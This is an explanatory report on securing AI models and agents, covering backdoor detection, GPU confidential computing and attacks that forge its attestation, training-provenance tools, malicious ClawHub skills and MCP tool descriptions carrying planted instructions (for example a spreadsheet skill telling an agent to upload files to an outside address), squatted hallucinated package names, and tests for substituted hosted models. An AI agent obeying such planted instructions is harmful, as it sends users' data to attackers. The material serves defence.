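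For half the alarms to be real, the detector must wrongly flag no more than about one clean model in 10,500. Showing this would take a test on more than 30,000 clean models with no false alarms. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging but still consistent with a false alarm rate of up to about 20%.

A second check could remove most of the false alarms. If another detector with the same error rates made its mistakes independently, about 2,500 false alarms and 90 correct ones would remain. In practice, both detectors might react to the same natural weakness. Reconstructing the trigger is more useful here, because the hub's staff can test the candidate trigger on new prompts and dismiss the alarm if it has no effect. If it does have an effect, they would still have to judge whether it was planted or is one of the many phrases that can make an ordinary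 model misbehave.

A vendor that checks only two or three models can investigate every alarm, but it shouldn't put much trust in a clean result. In the example, passing the test lowers the chance of a backdoor from one in 10,000 to about one in 190,000, and the second figure could be meaningless if an attacker had tested the model against the same detector beforehand. The vendor would do better to start with a signed model from a developer it has reason to trust, scan it as an extra precaution, and limit what the model can do in case the scan misses a backdoor.

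## Confidential computing on GPUs: hardware evidence of how a model was made and run

Searching a finished model for backdoors is unreliable, so users also want to know how its developer made it. A signed record of the training may be false, and outsiders can't check it by repeating the training. With confidential computing, the processor itself signs a statement of which program it ran, which provides another source of evidence. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs support this, with little loss of speed if the software is well tuned. But since 2025, researchers have shown that someone who can physically open a server can forge the evidence with cheap equipment.

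### How a trusted execution environment works

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that shields a program from the rest of the computer and can prove to outsiders which program it is running. Suppose the hospital rents a cloud server for its clinical-notes model and doesn't want the cloud company to read patient records. On an ordinary server, the company could read them through the hypervisor, the software that divides one machine among several customers. A TEE is meant to prevent this in four steps:

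1. As the hospital's software starts, the processor computes a hash of it and stores the hash where the software can't alter it later.
2. The processor encrypts the software's memory with keys that the hypervisor never receives.
3. On request, the processor puts the hash in a report and signs it with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The software can add a little data of its own, such as the hash of a file.
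4. The hospital's own computer checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected value. If both are correct, it sends the patient records.

Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, while Intel's older SGX protects a single program. A program with a serious security flaw still passes attestation if its hash matches the expected value.

### NVIDIA's version and what it costs

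Most of a language model's computation runs on GPUs, so protecting only the main processor would leave the weights and patient records exposed there. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes how, in NVIDIA's confidential mode, the GPU and its driver agree on a shared secret and use it to encrypt the traffic between them. The GPU also signs its own report, with a key derived from an identity built into the chip. The hospital then has two reports to check, one from the main processor and one from the GPU.

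*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same jobs run with confidential computing on and off, using a server with eight B200 GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) makes a similar comparison on one H100, an older GPU, in Google's cloud.

| Job | GPUs | Cost of protection |
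|---|---|---|
| Generating text, tuned software | 1 B200 | Under 1% |
| Generating text, tuned software | 4 B200s | 1.5% |
| Generating text, tuned software | 8 B200s | About 3% |
| Generating text, standard software | 1 B200 | 35–39% |
| Generating text, models with 7 and 30 billion weights | 1 H100 | 15% and 17% |
| Training, models with 41 and 43 billion weights | 8 B200s | 13% and 11% |
| Training the 41-billion model with 8-bit numbers | 8 B200s | 24% |

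The figures for generating text measure lost output, and those for training measure extra time. Wang and colleagues give 17.7% and 21.1% for the H100, but they divide the loss by the slower, protected speed. The table divides it by the normal speed, as Asad and Grunseid do.

Confidential computing barely slows the GPU's calculations, but it does slow communication with the GPU. Sending one command takes about 16 microseconds instead of 3.5, so a program that sends many small commands for every token loses a lot of time. In a simulated model with about 181 commands per step, each step took 2.41 times as long with protection, but bundling the commands reduced this to 1.04 times. Training on several GPUs slows down more because they constantly exchange results over encrypted links, which better software can't avoid. On eight GPUs, the overhead of protection fell from 14.4% for answers of 256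 tokens to 1.1% for answers of 2,048.

Newer hardware and better tuning probably both explain why the B200 results are so much better than the H100 ones, but neither study separated the two effects. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which probably benefits from low overhead figures, although they describe their set-up in detail and cite similar results from NVIDIA. *EnclaveX* (2026) found on an H200 that the overhead fell as the inputs grew longer and the GPU handled more requests together. A hospital that hasn't tested its own system could start by planning for the 15–25% spare capacity that Wang and colleagues recommend for a single H100.

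These studies measured speed and did not test whether the protection works. Wang and colleagues even ran their server without Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts the machine.

### Atlas: linking the steps of a model's history

A TEE's report covers one computer at one time, but a model's history has many steps, often in different organisations. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, built a system that links evidence from all the steps. For each one, such as cleaning a dataset or fine-tuning a model, Atlas does the following:

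1. It hashes every input and asks a verification service to compare the hashes with known good values and check the records of earlier steps.
2. It runs the step inside an Intel TDX virtual machine and records the software, the settings and the changes to the data or model.
3. It hashes the outputs and writes a record containing all these hashes, the TDX measurements and the hashes of the earlier records.
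4. It signs the record with a key generated inside the TEE and stores it in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed.

Suppose the vendor pays a contractor to fine-tune the clinical-notes model. If the contractor uses a different dataset, its hash won't match the approved dataset's. If the contractor changes the training software, the TDX measurement changes. If they leave out a step, the chain of records has a gap. The contractor could list the approved dataset in an ordinary signed record but train on another. AIBoMGen, the training platform by Vandendriessche and colleagues, prevents this too, but its users have to trust whoever runs the platform.

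The researchers, who work at Intel Labs, tested Atlas by fine-tuning BERT and a model that ranks search results. For the ranking model, they used two base models with about 2 billion weights each. Atlas added less than 8% overhead to training, a result they call preliminary. They argue from the design that Atlas would detect tampering, but they don't report any attempts to attack it. They also assume that the hardware has no known vulnerabilities, and they exclude physical attacks.

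The Atlas prototype has no attestation for GPUs, which is a serious limitation because developers train nearly all large models on them. NVIDIA's own attestation reports might provide it, but the published version of Atlas doesn't use them.

### Laminator and AICert

*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) proves separate facts about a dataset, a model or an answer, whereas Atlas records a whole history. Laminator runs small measuring programs inside Intel SGX. Each program reads its inputs, performs one calculation and produces a signed report with the result and the hashes of the files involved. A vendor could use such a report to prove to the hospital that a model achieved its advertised accuracy without revealing the weights or the test data.

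AICert uses a trusted platform module (TPM), a security component that stores hashes and signs reports about them. It comes from the start-up Mithril Security and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks. AICert works with ordinary GPUs, but the cloud company supplies the TPM, which is virtual, so users have to trust that company completely.

| System | Claim | Evidence | Models tested |
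|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | The model came from these inputs through these steps | Linked records with hashes and Intel TDX measurements | BERT, and a ranking model based on models of about 2 billion weights |
| Laminator | The dataset has a certain make-up, such as its share of women | SGX report with the dataset's hash and the figure | None needed |
| Laminator | This training data and design produced the model | SGX report with the hashes of the data, design and model | 12,290 to 14.7 million weights |
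| Laminator | The model has this accuracy | SGX report with the hashes of the model and test data, and the score | 12,290 to 14.7 million weights |
| Laminator | This model gave this answer to this input | SGX report with the hashes of the input, model and answer | 12,290 to 14.7 million weights |
| AICert | Fine-tuning with this code and data produced the model | TPM report with the hashes of the inputs and the weights | None reported; the sample settings use a model with 1.1 billion weights |

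Producing the evidence added at most 0.32% to Laminator's training time, compared with training inside SGX on an ordinary processor. That training was already slow, and a text model with fewer than 2 million weights took about two and a half days.

Signing each answer separately added 29 to 127 milliseconds, up to 40 times as long as the smallest model took to produce the answer. The researchers reduced this to between 1 and 102 milliseconds by attesting a signing key once and using it for every answer. They report the remaining delay as 0.17% to 1.17% of the normal time, but their timings give 17% to 117%. Most of this delay came from rehashing the input files, including the model, for every question. A real service could hash the model once at start-up, so the delay would probably be small for a language model that takes several seconds to answer.

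AICert doesn't yet detect poisoned models or datasets, as *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) acknowledges. The article therefore claims too much when it says earlier that a verifier can use AICert to confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors. AICert also works only for fine-tuning on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and nobody outside the project had audited it. Mithril Security's *AICert* (2023) warns users not to rely on the tool in production.

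### TEE.fail and the attacks that followed

All this evidence depends on the processor keeping its signing key secret. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted such keys from Intel servers. On AMD servers, it extracted other secret keys used by software inside the protected virtual machine. According to SC Media, the researchers used cheap off-the-shelf electronics to observe the traffic between the processor and its memory. The processors encrypt the same data at the same address identically every time, which leaves patterns that can reveal a key. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes it as a three-minute attack that also requires control of the operating system's kernel. TEE.fail works on the DDR5 memory in current servers, whereas two other attacks from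 2025, Battering RAM and WireTap, worked only on older DDR4 memory.

An attacker with a stolen Intel signing key can sign a report about a program that never ran. SecurityWeek reports that the signing keys also let an attacker bypass NVIDIA's GPU protection and run AI programs without any TEE. A customer who checked the reports would believe the protection was on.

Intel and AMD published advisories about TEE.fail, but SC Media reports that neither plans to fix it. Both companies hold that these protections are not designed to stop physical attacks. That position is consistent, but many customers would expect the protections to cover this attack.

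*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presents another small, low-cost device, which makes a server lose selected updates to its memory. The processor then reads old data and decrypts it correctly, because the encryption hides the data but doesn't show whether it is current. The researchers used the device to interfere with protected virtual machines on Intel and AMD servers and to forge Intel TDX reports. The attacker needs control of the server as well as access to its memory, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). The device is compact and runs at full speed, so an operator is less likely to notice it than earlier DDR5 devices, which were bulky and slowed the memory down.

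Some recent attacks need no physical access. *Mior* (2026) shows how a malicious hypervisor can read and change the memory of a virtual machine under AMD SEV-SNP, or forge its reports. *SKYFALL* describes another way for privileged software to read data from such machines. Updates can fix many such flaws, and customers can refuse to use machines whose reports show an outdated version. But each flaw leaves customers exposed until the update arrives.

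A hospital might also check one machine and then send its data to another. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarises research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. The team found that an attacker could redirect a connection to a compromised machine while the customer's software verified a genuine server. They tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The affected products include the system Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately.

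### Why it matters whose building the server is in

TEE.fail and DDRop both require an attacker who has physical access to the machine and controls its software. In the hospital's own server room, that attacker would have to be a dishonest employee or an intruder. Locks, cameras and staff checks address most of this risk, and the TEE still gives some protection if someone breaks in over the network.

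Some of a supplier's data-centre staff already have both kinds of access, and they are the people the hospital used a TEE to keep out. A large cloud company has a lot to lose by attacking its customers, so a hospital may reasonably accept the risk. But it then relies on the company's honesty and security as well as on the chip.

Evidence about training is even more vulnerable, because the person with access to the server may want to falsify it. A dishonest developer could extract a signing key from an Intel server it owns and use it to sign a false training history. If a verifier accepts reports from any genuine Intel processor, one compromised machine anywhere could be enough, even if it wasn't used to train the model. Verifiers could instead accept reports only from listed machines in buildings that an independent organisation inspects, though they would then have to trust the inspectors.

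Confidential GPUs are a commercial product that a hospital can already rent, and they are worth using as an extra layer of protection. Atlas, Laminator and AICert are prototypes, and their records aren't yet strong enough to settle a dispute with a dishonest developer.

### Evidence that needs no trusted chip

A verifier could avoid relying on the developer's hardware by repeating parts of the training. The developer keeps a transcript that includes the data, the settings and copies of the weights saved at intervals. The verifier starts from one saved copy, repeats the training up to the next and accepts the result if the new weights are close enough to that next copy. Rounding differences build up over a whole training run, which is the main difficulty in repeating one, but they stay small over a short stretch.

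*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) added two checks. The developer commits in advance to the random numbers that the training will use, so it can't choose convenient ones later. The verifier also tests how well the model remembers particular examples. Models temporarily remember recent examples unusually well, so this helps show whether an example was in the training data. In the paper's experiments, these checks caught every attack known from earlier research on proofs of how a model was trained.

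Repeating 20 of 1,000 segments takes about 2% of the computation used in the original training, but has only a 2% chance of catching a developer who cheated in one segment. An attacker may be able to hide small changes within the permitted difference, as Liu and Tsai did with quantized models. Duddu and colleagues point out that other researchers have evaded an earlier method for proving how a model was trained. The verifier also needs to see the data and the weights, which many developers keep secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore suggests repeating the training in a data centre that both sides trust.

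Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for such a data centre. They prove mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing anything about its secret inputs. A developer could prove that a given dataset produced a given model, and anyone could check the proof without seeing the dataset or the model, and without trusting the developer's processor.

The difficulty is that producing the proof takes so much computation. Duddu and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment with logistic regression, a simple statistical model with about one weight for each attribute in the data. Training the model for one pass through 262,144 records of 1,024 attributes each, and proving it, took 72 seconds. A language model with 7 billion weights is nearly seven million times as large and uses more complicated functions. In 2024, Duddu and colleagues still considered proofs of training for neural networks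 an open problem because of the computation required. Newer methods may be faster, but they would have to improve enormously to cover a large model's whole training.

Proving that a model gave a particular answer is easier than proving how it was trained, because answering one question takes far less computation than training. Researchers have built such proofs for language models. A hospital could use one to confirm that a supplier had run the agreed model, but not to check whether the answer was medically correct.

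### What none of these methods covers

A TEE's report is only as trustworthy as the chip that signs it. If somebody altered its design, manufacture or firmware before delivery, the chip could sign reports about programs it never ran, and the hospital's check would still succeed. A thief who obtained the manufacturer's certification keys could make a counterfeit chip look genuine. The hospital has no practical way to compare the billions of transistors in a GPU with the intended design, so it has to trust the manufacturer and everyone who handled the chip. Repeating the calculation on other hardware, or requiring a zero-knowledge proof, could expose a chip that gives wrong results, but not one that calculates correctly while secretly copying patient records.

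Poisoned data also passes all these checks if the developer processes it exactly as declared. Suppose a training dataset contains 250 poisoned documents that nobody has noticed. Atlas records the dataset's correct hash, and the TEE confirms that the declared program used it. A verifier who repeats part of the training gets nearly the same weights, and a zero-knowledge proof would be valid too, but the model still has a backdoor. Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* explains that AICert certifies only that specific code ran on some data, and that users have to check the code and the data independently.

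## ClawHub: vetting the skills and tools that AI agents install

A hospital that has checked an agent's model, software and hardware can still lose data through an add-on the agent installs later. In early 2026, attackers uploaded more than a thousand malicious add-ons to ClawHub, the public registry for the AI agent OpenClaw. ClawHub now scans everything it lists, but the scanners miss some attacks and raise many false alarms. Isolating the agent and pinning each add-on to an exact version are more dependable, because neither requires predicting how a model will respond to a piece of text.

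### What skills and tool servers contain

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on its user's computer, where it can execute commands, edit files and use the network. Users extend it with agent skills. A skill is a folder with a file called SKILL.md, which contains a name, a description and instructions in plain language. Some skill folders also contain scripts. When the agent uses a skill, the model reads the instructions and follows them with all the agent's permissions.

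*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for summarising spreadsheets whose last step tells the agent to upload the file to an outside address to "validate" it. This sends the data off the computer even if the skill's folder contains no code. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that such a skill needs no software vulnerability, because the agent already has access to files, the command line and stored passwords. The poisoned chat templates on Hugging Face exploited agents in a similar way.

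Agents also use tool servers, many of which follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as a database search, and sends the agent a written description of each one. The model reads these descriptions to decide which tool to use, so an attacker can put instructions in them too. The server's code may also do things that aren't in the description. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, notes that MCP servers don't declare what access they need, so a tool for searching files could also run commands.

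### The malicious skills of early 2026

In January 2026, anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish on ClawHub. *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy CERT, dates the first malicious skill to 27 January. Four days later, seven accounts released 386 malicious skills, and one of those accounts released 354 of them. The security company Koi examined all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, and on 1 February it disclosed that 341 were malicious. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) attributes 335 of these to one campaign.

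The campaign's skills offered features such as cryptocurrency tools and video summaries. Their documentation looked professional and had a "Prerequisites" section, which listed a helper program to install first. On Windows, this was a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners can't see inside. On a Mac, the user had to paste in a command, which installed a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The other six skills worked differently. Two of them contained working code for searching a prediction market, plus one line that gave the attacker control of the computer whenever someone ran a search.

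Published counts of malicious skills range from 76 to 1,184 because they measure different things:

- Koi's 341 covers what was on ClawHub at the start of February. By 16 February it had found 824, while the registry had grown to over 10,700 skills.
- Antiy CERT's 1,184 covers every malicious package it found in ClawHub's history up to 5 February, including ones that ClawHub had already removed. Twelve accounts published them, and two of those accounts were responsible for 90%.
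- The 76 in *Technical Report* (2026) are cases that its researchers confirmed by hand. They didn't have time to check everything their scanner flagged.

Many of these skills were copies. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, 607 of which used a fake prerequisite. When Yang and colleagues removed the duplicates, 193 remained, and they judged 148 of those to be deliberately malicious. The number of victims is unknown. Sixty packages still online when Antiy CERT wrote its report had 14,285 downloads, but users were infected only if they also followed the instructions.

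### What ClawHub changed

ClawHub removed most of the malicious skills and let users report others. According to Antiy CERT, ClawHub automatically hides any skill that three different users report. This helps only after people have noticed a problem, and an attacker with three accounts might be able to hide legitimate skills.

In February, OpenClaw also began checking skills with VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service. TechInformed's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning for ClawHub skills* reports that ClawHub computes a hash of each upload and looks it up in VirusTotal. *OpenClaw Turns to VirusTotal After Malicious Skills Expose Agent Security Gaps* (Verma, 2026) adds that VirusTotal scans unknown files in detail, and that ClawHub approves safe files automatically and shows suspicious ones with a warning. ClawHub has since added scanners from NVIDIA and Tencent to its own set of rules.

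In June, people unconnected with the project were found publishing skills under names beginning with "@OpenClaw/" or "@ClawHub/". DoNews' *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能*, a machine-written news brief, reports that there were 23 such skills and that ClawHub removed them within days and tightened its naming rules. It mentions no evidence that they contained malicious code.

### How well the scanners work

Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. Some apply fixed rules, while others ask a language model to judge the skill. The table shows ClawHub's three scanners and the one with the best overall score, skill-vetter, which no registry uses.

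| Scanner | Language model | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own rules | None | 7.4% | 0% |
| NVIDIA's SkillSpector | Qwen3.6 | 68.7% | 7.0% |
| NVIDIA's SkillSpector | GPT-5.4 | 94.2% | 22.2% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | GPT-5.4 | 86.1% | 8.5% |
| skill-vetter | Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% |

Scanners that use a language model did much better than those that use only rules, but their results varied a lot with the choice of model. Many false alarms came from ordinary behaviour. For example, one scanner blocked a telephone-call skill for sending its API key to the service that had issued the key. In 324 of 412 missed attacks across three models, AI-Infra-Guard found the suspicious behaviour but then classified it as harmless on review.

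SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8% of the roughly 84,560 ClawHub skills for which Yang and colleagues had its reports. That is almost 39,000 skills, far more than anyone has found to be malicious, so a user can't learn much from the warning.

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared the three scanners that ClawHub used in June: VirusTotal, a rule-based scanner and a language-model scanner. Their results differed on 23,702 of 61,990 skills. Two reviewers judged 180 skills by hand. Of the skills they considered worrying, the language-model scanner had flagged 61%, VirusTotal 25% and the rule-based scanner 22%. These figures are lower than most of Yang and colleagues' partly because the reviewers also counted skills that deserved a closer look but weren't clearly malicious. The sample came from only 276 skills whose files could be matched exactly, so it may not represent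 the whole registry.

Neither study let an attacker adapt a skill to a particular scanner, as real attackers do. Unit 42 found one skill that exceeded the scanners' size limits. In November, ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) described a malicious skill on another registry, skills.sh, that had passed three independent security audits.

### Declared permissions and isolation

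Phone apps have to ask before they use the camera or contacts, and skills could work the same way. A weather skill would declare that it only needs to read from the network, and the agent's software would block everything else. Almost no skills declare any permissions now. Xiong and Zhang searched 64,324 skills for signs of twelve sensitive abilities, such as running commands or reading passwords. Only 450 of the 153,986 matches came from a declared permission. The rest came from searching the text, where a match may only be a mention of an ability the skill doesn't need.

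A declaration also has no effect unless software outside the model enforces it. Isolation limits what the agent can do even when a skill declares nothing. The user runs the agent in a container or virtual machine that holds only the files for the current task, has no stored passwords, and can connect only to approved addresses. If the spreadsheet skill's instructions then lead the agent to try uploading a file to an unapproved address, the connection fails. VirusTotal (2026) warns that without such a sandbox, an attack through OpenClaw can affect practically the user's entire system.

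Isolation would not have stopped the most common attack of early 2026 if users followed the "Prerequisites" themselves, because the malware then ran outside the agent's sandbox. Isolation also can't prevent harm from actions the agent is allowed to take. For example, Unit 42 found a skill that inserted affiliate links to earn money for its author. An agent allowed to shop online needs access to shops, so a network filter would probably let these links through.

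### Signed publishers and pinned descriptions

A signature could show who published a skill, but *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that no marketplace ties published skills to verified identities. Verifying identities would make it harder for attackers to replace banned accounts. It would also expose impostors if users know which publisher to expect.

Valid signatures can also mislead. The fake skills that ThreatRoundup describes contained a genuine, validly signed updater for the text editor Notepad++, which loaded a malicious file beside it. The attacker also used a stolen GitHub token to add malware to 20 real developers' repositories, where an automatic release system could have signed it, as LiteLLM's did.

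Pinning protects against changes made after a user approves a tool. An MCP server can send a harmless tool description for approval and later add an instruction to include the user's passwords in every request. To prevent this, the agent's software can save a hash of the tool's name, description and input format when the user approves it. If the hash differs at a later connection, the software blocks the tool until somebody reviews the new text.

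MCPShield, one of the tools that Bhardwaj surveys, uses hashes in this way to detect changes to MCP server configurations. The same method works for a skill's folder. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, attackers have cloned popular skills and later added code that steals credentials. A user who had pinned the harmless version would not have received that code.

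Pinning covers only the text that the software hashed. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a security company published a skill that directed agents to a web page for further instructions. After the skill passed every check, the company replaced the page, and the skill's hash stayed the same. A careful user would save a copy of the linked page, pin that too and block the original address. A remote MCP server can also change its code without changing its description, and the user's software can't detect that change by hashing.

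### What formal analysis can prove

Bhardwaj's tool, SkillFortify, tries to prove that a skill can't exceed its declared permissions. It considers eight kinds of resource, including files, the network and the command line, and four levels of access: none, read, write and admin. It works out what the skill needs from patterns in its text and code. A web address means at least read access to the network, for example, and a shell command means write access to the command line. SkillFortify then checks, for every resource r:

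inferred access(r) ≤ declared access(r)

Suppose a weather skill declares only read access to the network, but its script also reads a secret from the computer's settings and posts it to a website. SkillFortify infers read access to the settings and write access to the network, so it reports two violations. Bhardwaj proves that if SkillFortify reports no violations, the skill never exceeds its declared access, within the behaviours that the analysis models.

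The proof assumes that the patterns recognise every relevant operation, but a skill can assemble a command while it runs, or download one. An instruction such as "make sure our partner has a copy" contains no web address or command. The agent's response to it depends on the model, the conversation and the available tools. Formal analysis relies on rules that define what each line of a program does, but no such rules exist for how a language model interprets a sentence. The comparison also requires a declaration, which hardly any skill on ClawHub has.

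Bhardwaj tested SkillFortify on 540 generated skills and server configurations, half of them malicious. It caught 250 of the 270 malicious ones (92.6%) and raised no false alarms. Simple pattern matching found all 250, and a further check of data flow found no others, so the detection rate is little evidence of the proof's value. The absence of false alarms also means less than it seems to, because Bhardwaj generated the harmless examples without suspicious patterns. In Yang and colleagues' test, which used more varied skills, the best purely rule-based scanner flagged half of the harmless ones.

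The guarantee would be more useful with a sandbox that enforces the declared permissions while the skill runs. Bhardwaj proves what such a sandbox would achieve but has not built one yet.

### Packages that coding models invent

SkillFortify did worst on attacks that rely on names. It caught four of eight skills whose names imitated popular ones, and none of eight that used the name of a company's private package. Nothing inside a skill shows that its name is deceptive, so a scanner needs a list of legitimate names to check the name against.

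Coding models create a related problem when they recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can register one of these invented names on a public index such as PyPI and wait for a model to suggest it again. An agent that installs packages without asking may then run the attacker's code within seconds.

For *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code, and 19.7% of the packages the models recommended didn't exist. The rate averaged 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. When the researchers repeated prompts that had produced invented names, 43% of those names appeared in all ten attempts, so an attacker could predict which ones to register.

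Those models are several generations old, so the percentages should not be applied to current ones. Newer models write better code, and many agents can search a package index before installing anything. A company can measure how often its own agent invents names by giving it typical tasks and checking every suggested name against the index. But checking that a name exists doesn't help once an attacker has registered it, and neither does a release delay if the attacker did so months ago. Letting the agent install only packages on an approved list prevents the attack however often the model invents names.

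### Which defences work on any agent

Isolation, pinning, signature checks and lists of approved packages work even if the model obeys every malicious instruction it reads, because ordinary software enforces them. They have to run outside the agent's control, since an agent that can edit its own list of approved addresses can add any address it wants. Scanners that use fixed rules don't depend on a model either, but they miss too much.

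Other defences rely on a model's judgement. If a company only tells its agent to ignore suspicious instructions, a persuasive skill may still succeed. A scanner that uses a language model has the same weakness, because it has to read the attacker's text to judge it. Asking a person to confirm risky actions can help, but the victims of the fake prerequisites thought they were following normal installation steps.

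The hospital's vendor would be safest writing the few skills its agent needs, or copying existing ones after reading them and removing links to outside instructions. It can then pin the approved files and run the agent in a sandbox that limits the agent to the systems it needs. The agent may still be able to change a patient's record or send a message, and whether it misuses that access depends on how well the model resists malicious text.

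## Hosted models that change without notice: checking what a provider serves

Many companies use a model through a provider's interface (API) and never receive its files, so they can't hash the files or search the weights for backdoors. The provider may also change the model at any time. Statistical tests can detect many substitutions from the model's answers alone, often for less than a dollar. But the best tests need public weights, and they can miss a lightly compressed copy or the previous release of the same model.

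### What the customer can see

Suppose the vendor of the clinical-notes system stops running its own model and buys access to one from the model's developer, a hosting company that runs open-weight models, or a gateway that forwards requests to other companies. In each case, the vendor sees the answers, the bill and the model name that the service supplies. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that such customers have to check the model after the fact, without access to the provider's internal logs. A provider could use a TEE to prove which model it runs, but a customer can't get this proof without the provider's cooperation.

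Asking the model for its name doesn't help either, because a gateway can easily fake the reply by adding hidden instructions to the prompt. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) avoided such questions for this reason in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known evidence that a hosted model can change. It tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, which is close to chance because half the numbers were prime. Over the same period, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

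The prompt included an instruction to think step by step. The March version did so, in answers averaging 638 characters. The June version usually wrote only "Yes" or "No" and called nearly every number composite. Without the instruction, the March version scored 59.6%, so most of the drop came from the June version not following the instruction.

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply to the study's first version, objected that the researchers had measured a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. That version tested only prime numbers, and Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reports that accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. The critics added 500 composite numbers with no prime factor below 30 and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version "composite", so neither could really do the task. Chen and colleagues later drew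 their composites at random. Most random composites have a small factor that is easy to spot, which may explain why the March version still reached 84%.

The objection is right about ability, but a customer's software can fail even if the model's ability hasn't changed. In the same study, the June version more often added ordinary text around its code. A programmer could ignore the extra text, but a program that ran the whole answer as code would crash.

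### Fixed versions and retirement dates

OpenAI offered both versions of GPT-4 to API users as dated snapshots, which let Chen and colleagues compare them. These users therefore had an earlier version to return to, although Cesarano and Monperrus write that GPT-4's customers had none. But *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* notes that OpenAI kept snapshots for only a few months at the time.

OpenAI and Anthropic now sell versions that are supposed to stay fixed, and publish retirement dates for them. The vendor should request a specific version, since a general name may start to refer to a newer model. Anthropic has promised at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, but that may be short for a hospital supplier that has to repeat its clinical tests. The vendor also can't keep a private copy of a closed model, though it could if the weights were open.

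A fixed version name doesn't guarantee that the service stays the same, because the provider could keep the name but change the precision of the weights, the serving software or the hidden instructions. Some APIs return a "system fingerprint", a code that typically changes when the provider replaces the model. This helps users notice changes made by an honest provider, but the operator of a dishonest gateway could presumably return any code.

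### Comparing two sets of answers

A customer can test the promise by comparing the service's answers with answers from a trusted copy of the model. Language models choose words partly at random, so two honest answers to the same prompt usually differ. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compared whole sets of answers. Their test counts the positions at which two answers have the same token or character, then calculates

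D = (average matches within the trusted set) + (average matches within the service's set) − 2 × (average matches between the sets)

If both sets come from the same model, all three averages should be similar and D should be close to zero. If answers match in 20 positions on average within each set but in only 14 between the sets, D is 12. The test compares this value with the values of D that chance alone would produce.

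With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% against changes such as quantization. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 differed from the published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A difference doesn't show that the host used another model, because quantization or a wrongly implemented setting can also cause one. (The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the hosts whose services all passed.)

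Later work found the test less dependable. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the test detected quantized versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time. Different serving software could also make the same model look like two different ones.

A customer of a closed model has no trusted copy, but can compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones. The customer would have to save a few hundred answers when it approves the model. The comparison can reveal a later change, but not whether the model was the right one to begin with. A customer of a gateway can also use the developer's official API as the reference.

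### Detecting a cheaper substitute in 200 requests

A dishonest host may replace the model for only some requests, which saves money and is harder to notice. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for this. Its null hypothesis is that the service always runs the advertised model, in any of the ways an honest host might configure it. The alternative is that another model writes some of the answers. The test has four steps:

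1. The customer sends 200 different prompts and collects one answer to each.
2. The customer runs the advertised model on its own computer and measures how surprising each answer is to that model. The score is z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation, where a token's surprise is the negative logarithm of its probability.
3. The software adjusts one setting, the temperature, until the scores average about zero. Temperature controls how random a model's choices are, and this step removes differences that affect all the answers together.
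4. It counts the answers with z above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than an honest host would plausibly produce.

For example, if the expected surprise is 40 with a standard deviation of 5, an answer with a surprise of 58 has a z of 3.6 and counts as suspicious. To set the limit on suspicious answers, the researchers simulated audits of honest hosts with 16 to 19 different configurations. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was seven out of 200.

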